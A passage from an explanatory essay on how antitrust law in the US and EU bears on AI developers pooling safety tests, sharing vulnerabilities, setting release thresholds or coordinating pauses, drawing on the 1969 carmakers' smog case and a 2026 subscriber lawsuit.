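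Even so, pooling could lead to price or wage fixing. Six developers can agree how much each pays into a $20 million testing fund. If they also agree to add $1 a month to every subscription to cover the cost, they have fixed part of a price. The fund can set its own employees' salaries, but if the six developers agreed never to offer any red-teamer more than $500,000 a year, they would be fixing wages, which the Justice Department has prosecuted as a crime.

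Safety itself might not count as a benefit under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this defence. Developers can usually defend a pooled test without relying on safety, because pooling lowers each developer's costs and helps small companies test as thoroughly as large ones.

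The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue. A private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times the actual damage, so even a small risk of losing can outweigh the savings from pooling. Six developers that share one $0.4 million virology test, instead of each running their own, save $2 million in total. If they had a 2% chance of losing a suit over $50 million of damage, the expected cost would be $3 million with triple damages and $1 million without.

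### The cooperative research law

In 1984 Congress passed a law to reduce this risk for joint research. Its supporters had argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and to bodies that write technical standards in 2004.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) covers joint experiments, the testing of basic engineering techniques, and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge such work under the rule of reason, and a venture that wins in court may recover its legal fees. According to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, both protections apply automatically, but a venture must notify the government to limit damages to the actual loss.

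The venture has 90 days from signing a written agreement to notify the Justice Department and the FTC. It sends a letter giving its name, members and aims, along with a draft public notice. The limit on damages applies once the Justice Department publishes the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rest of the filing stays confidential. If members join or leave, or the venture's aims change, it has 90 days from the change to file an update.

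The act doesn't protect agreements to restrict sales or divide markets, or exchanges of price and cost information that aren't reasonably required for the research. Felstead points out that the act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to people "making or performing a contract", so developers that swap tests informally may have less protection than those that sign an agreement.

At least one body that works on AI safety has filed. MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, first notified the government in September 2020, four years before it released AILuminate. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025) records 23 new members and one departure, which suggests that filing has become routine for the consortium, but it doesn't mention safety tests. Whether the limit on damages covers MLCommons's safety tests depends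 on how it described its work in its filings.

The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have filed. The deadline for its 2025 information-sharing agreement has probably passed, but a new project, such as a second biology trial, could start with its own contract and filing. The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might find it harder to qualify as a standards body, which the act requires to be open, balance different interests, work by consensus and allow appeals. Even if it qualified, the protection wouldn't extend to the companies that take part.

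### Which activities are risky?

The table applies Felstead's analysis to five things that developers might do together.

| Activity | Legal risk | Main concern | A safer way to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a common test | Low | Members might agree to do no other testing | Leave members free to run and publish their own tests |
| Exchange vulnerabilities | Low | Reports might include business plans | Leave out prices, customers and launch dates |
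| Share results for unreleased models | Medium | Rivals learn what is coming and adjust their plans | Have an outside tester pass on only the safety findings |
| Agree on a common release threshold | High | It could keep products off the market | Have an independent body publish a threshold that each company is free to adopt |
| Agree to delay | Very high | It limits output directly | Ask the government to require the delay |

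The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may give extra protection to companies that exchange vulnerabilities. It exempts them from antitrust law when they share signs of cyber threats, or ways to defend against them, for security purposes. A stolen password or a method of breaking into a model's servers would seem to qualify, but it is less clear that the exemption covers a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a virus. Congress originally set the act to expire in September 2025, so a joint body can rely on the exemption only if Congress keeps renewing it.

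Results for unreleased models are harder to share safely because rivals can learn from them who is ahead and when a launch is near. Felstead warns that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model could infer this without being told.

The legal risk of a release threshold depends on who sets it and whether companies commit to one another to follow it. Suppose an independent body recommends extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a virology test. A developer that reads the recommendation and decides alone to follow it has made no agreement with its rivals. If six developers promise one another to hold back any model that scores above 50%, they have agreed to limit what they sell.

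Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to apply the same distinction to a pause. Developers could each pause separately under public pressure, which carries little antitrust risk if they have no agreement. They could sign a contract to pause together, which a court might well condemn per se. Or each could sign a contract with the same outside auditor and promise to stop whenever any developer's model failed the auditor's tests. That is still risky because one company's failure would hold back another's product, but an independent auditor with objective tests would strengthen the argument for the rule of reason. If a law required the pause, obeying it would not break antitrust law.

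*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), a shorter article for the legal website Lawfare, reaches much the same conclusions but puts more weight on how legal uncertainty deters collaboration. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models in 2025 because they feared scrutiny. The longer paper notes the same limit without giving that explanation. Neither piece cites evidence that fear of scrutiny was the reason, and both companies had obvious commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival. Felstead also sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 cybersecurity law already covers some exchanges between AI developers, whereas the longer paper treats that law as a model for a new one.

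A club can usually charge for a test it has built, but excluding developers that don't pay creates a different risk. If insurers or governments begin to require the test, a developer that can't get it may be unable to sell its models and could accuse the members of shutting out a competitor. Offering access at a reasonable price would make that claim much weaker.

### The carmakers' smog case

Joint safety research can also slow progress on safety, as the US government alleged in a case against the country's largest carmakers. By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. The companies worked on the problem together through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without royalties. Any company could use what the others invented, so none could gain much of an advantage by inventing better controls.

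In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete on pollution controls. According to the complaint, they had agreed that no company would publicise its own solution to gain an advantage, and that all would install new equipment on the same date.

The complaint described three delays. The first involved a simple device that sent gases leaking from the engine back into the cylinders to burn. In 1961 the companies allegedly agreed to wait an extra year before installing it outside California, although some had been willing to go ahead. In 1962 and 1963 they allegedly delayed an improvement to the device. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models.

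California approved four exhaust devices from outside suppliers that June, and under state law the approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could have their own devices ready for 1966 after all.

The case ended without a trial in October 1969, when a federal judge in Los Angeles approved a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The companies admitted no wrongdoing. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential research on those controls. It also required them to license the patents covered by their sharing agreement free of charge, and restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards. New York City tried to intervene because the settlement would leave it with no findings to use in its own claim for damages, but the Supreme Court let the decree stand in 1970.

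The government therefore never proved that pooling slowed the controls. The companies may have honestly doubted that the devices would work, but their sudden change of plan in 1964 suggests that competition from the suppliers pushed them to move faster.

An AI testing pool could cause the same sort of delay. Suppose developer A is ready to add a new safeguard this year to win hospital customers, but the pool's six members agree to wait two years until all of them can add it. A's customers go without the safeguard in the meantime, even if the joint research is good. Joint statements to regulators can also be dangerous, because if all six developers rely on the same pool and say a test is impossible, the regulator may have nobody else to ask. Members should therefore stay free to add safeguards before the rest of the pool, and outside testers should be able to offer alternatives.

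### Waivers, guidelines and a lawsuit

Developers have less official guidance than they used to. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for agreements the agencies would normally leave alone. A research venture could qualify if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for its work. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. By July 2026 they were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), but they do not appear to have issued a replacement. Restoring the safety zone for research would not help much, since a pool of all the leading developers would leave few comparable efforts outside it.

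The debate intensified on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI supported a slowdown but thought that developers did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin reassuring the public. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded in agreement that day.

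Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a California federal court. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

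The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement. Rivals often take the same public position without one, and courts don't treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. The suit concerns the pace of development, so a ruling against the companies would not make a shared virology test illegal. The suit does show the limits of official guidance, because a Justice Department promise not to sue doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

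Proposals in Congress have focused more on sharing information than on delay. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill introduced in July by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. No such exemption appears to have become law by early December.

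The administration has been hostile to the companies' requests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, much broader than the waiver for conversations that Amodei proposed. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) share his doubts and call the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

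In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether developers that agree to slow or coordinate releases need special protection. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications", which fairly describes what the government alleged in the smog case. The Chamber, a business lobby, didn't name the respondents or publish a count, so the answers don't show how common these views are among antitrust experts. The question was also about slowing or coordinating releases, so the answers give no reason to think that experts see ordinary joint testing as a problem.

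### The rules in Europe

EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but Regulation 2023/1066 provides an automatic exemption for joint research. Rivals can use it if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25% and all of them can use the results. The largest AI developers would probably exceed that share. They could still work together, but they would have to judge for themselves whether the benefits reach customers, whether each restriction is necessary and whether enough competition remains. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), so Europe has no equivalent of the waiver that Amodei wants. Companies can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question.

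In 2021, in a case similar to the smog case, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission objected to only some of the companies' technical cooperation. By the same reasoning, AI developers may develop a common minimum test together but must not agree to do only the minimum.

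### Obstacle or excuse?

The law is a small obstacle to cost sharing alone. For years, MLCommons has brought competitors together to build tests. The Frontier Model Forum's members pay for joint work and share information about vulnerabilities, and chipmakers ran a much larger research programme through SEMATECH. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

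Developers could also have done more to remove the doubt. Filing under the 1993 act takes little more than a letter and a draft notice. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. In 2025 Felstead knew of no legal barrier to such a request but wrote that no frontier developer had yet made one. Developers may have held back because the department might decline to give its view, which could leave them more worried than before. Even a favourable answer states only what the department intends at the time.

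Competition law is a more serious obstacle to the agreements that might matter most just before a release, such as agreements to compare unreleased models or jointly delay releasing them. Lawyers have good reason to be cautious about these agreements, and clear guidance could help. An independent tester can do some of this work without passing commercial secrets between rivals, but only a government can safely require all the developers to wait.

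Competition law therefore doesn't explain why developers pool so little money for ordinary tests. Free riding is a better explanation, because it happens even when pooling is plainly legal. A developer that cites antitrust law as its reason for staying out of a joint biology trial should be able to name the term of the agreement that worries its lawyers. If they are worried about sharing launch dates or prices, the developers can run the trial without sharing them.
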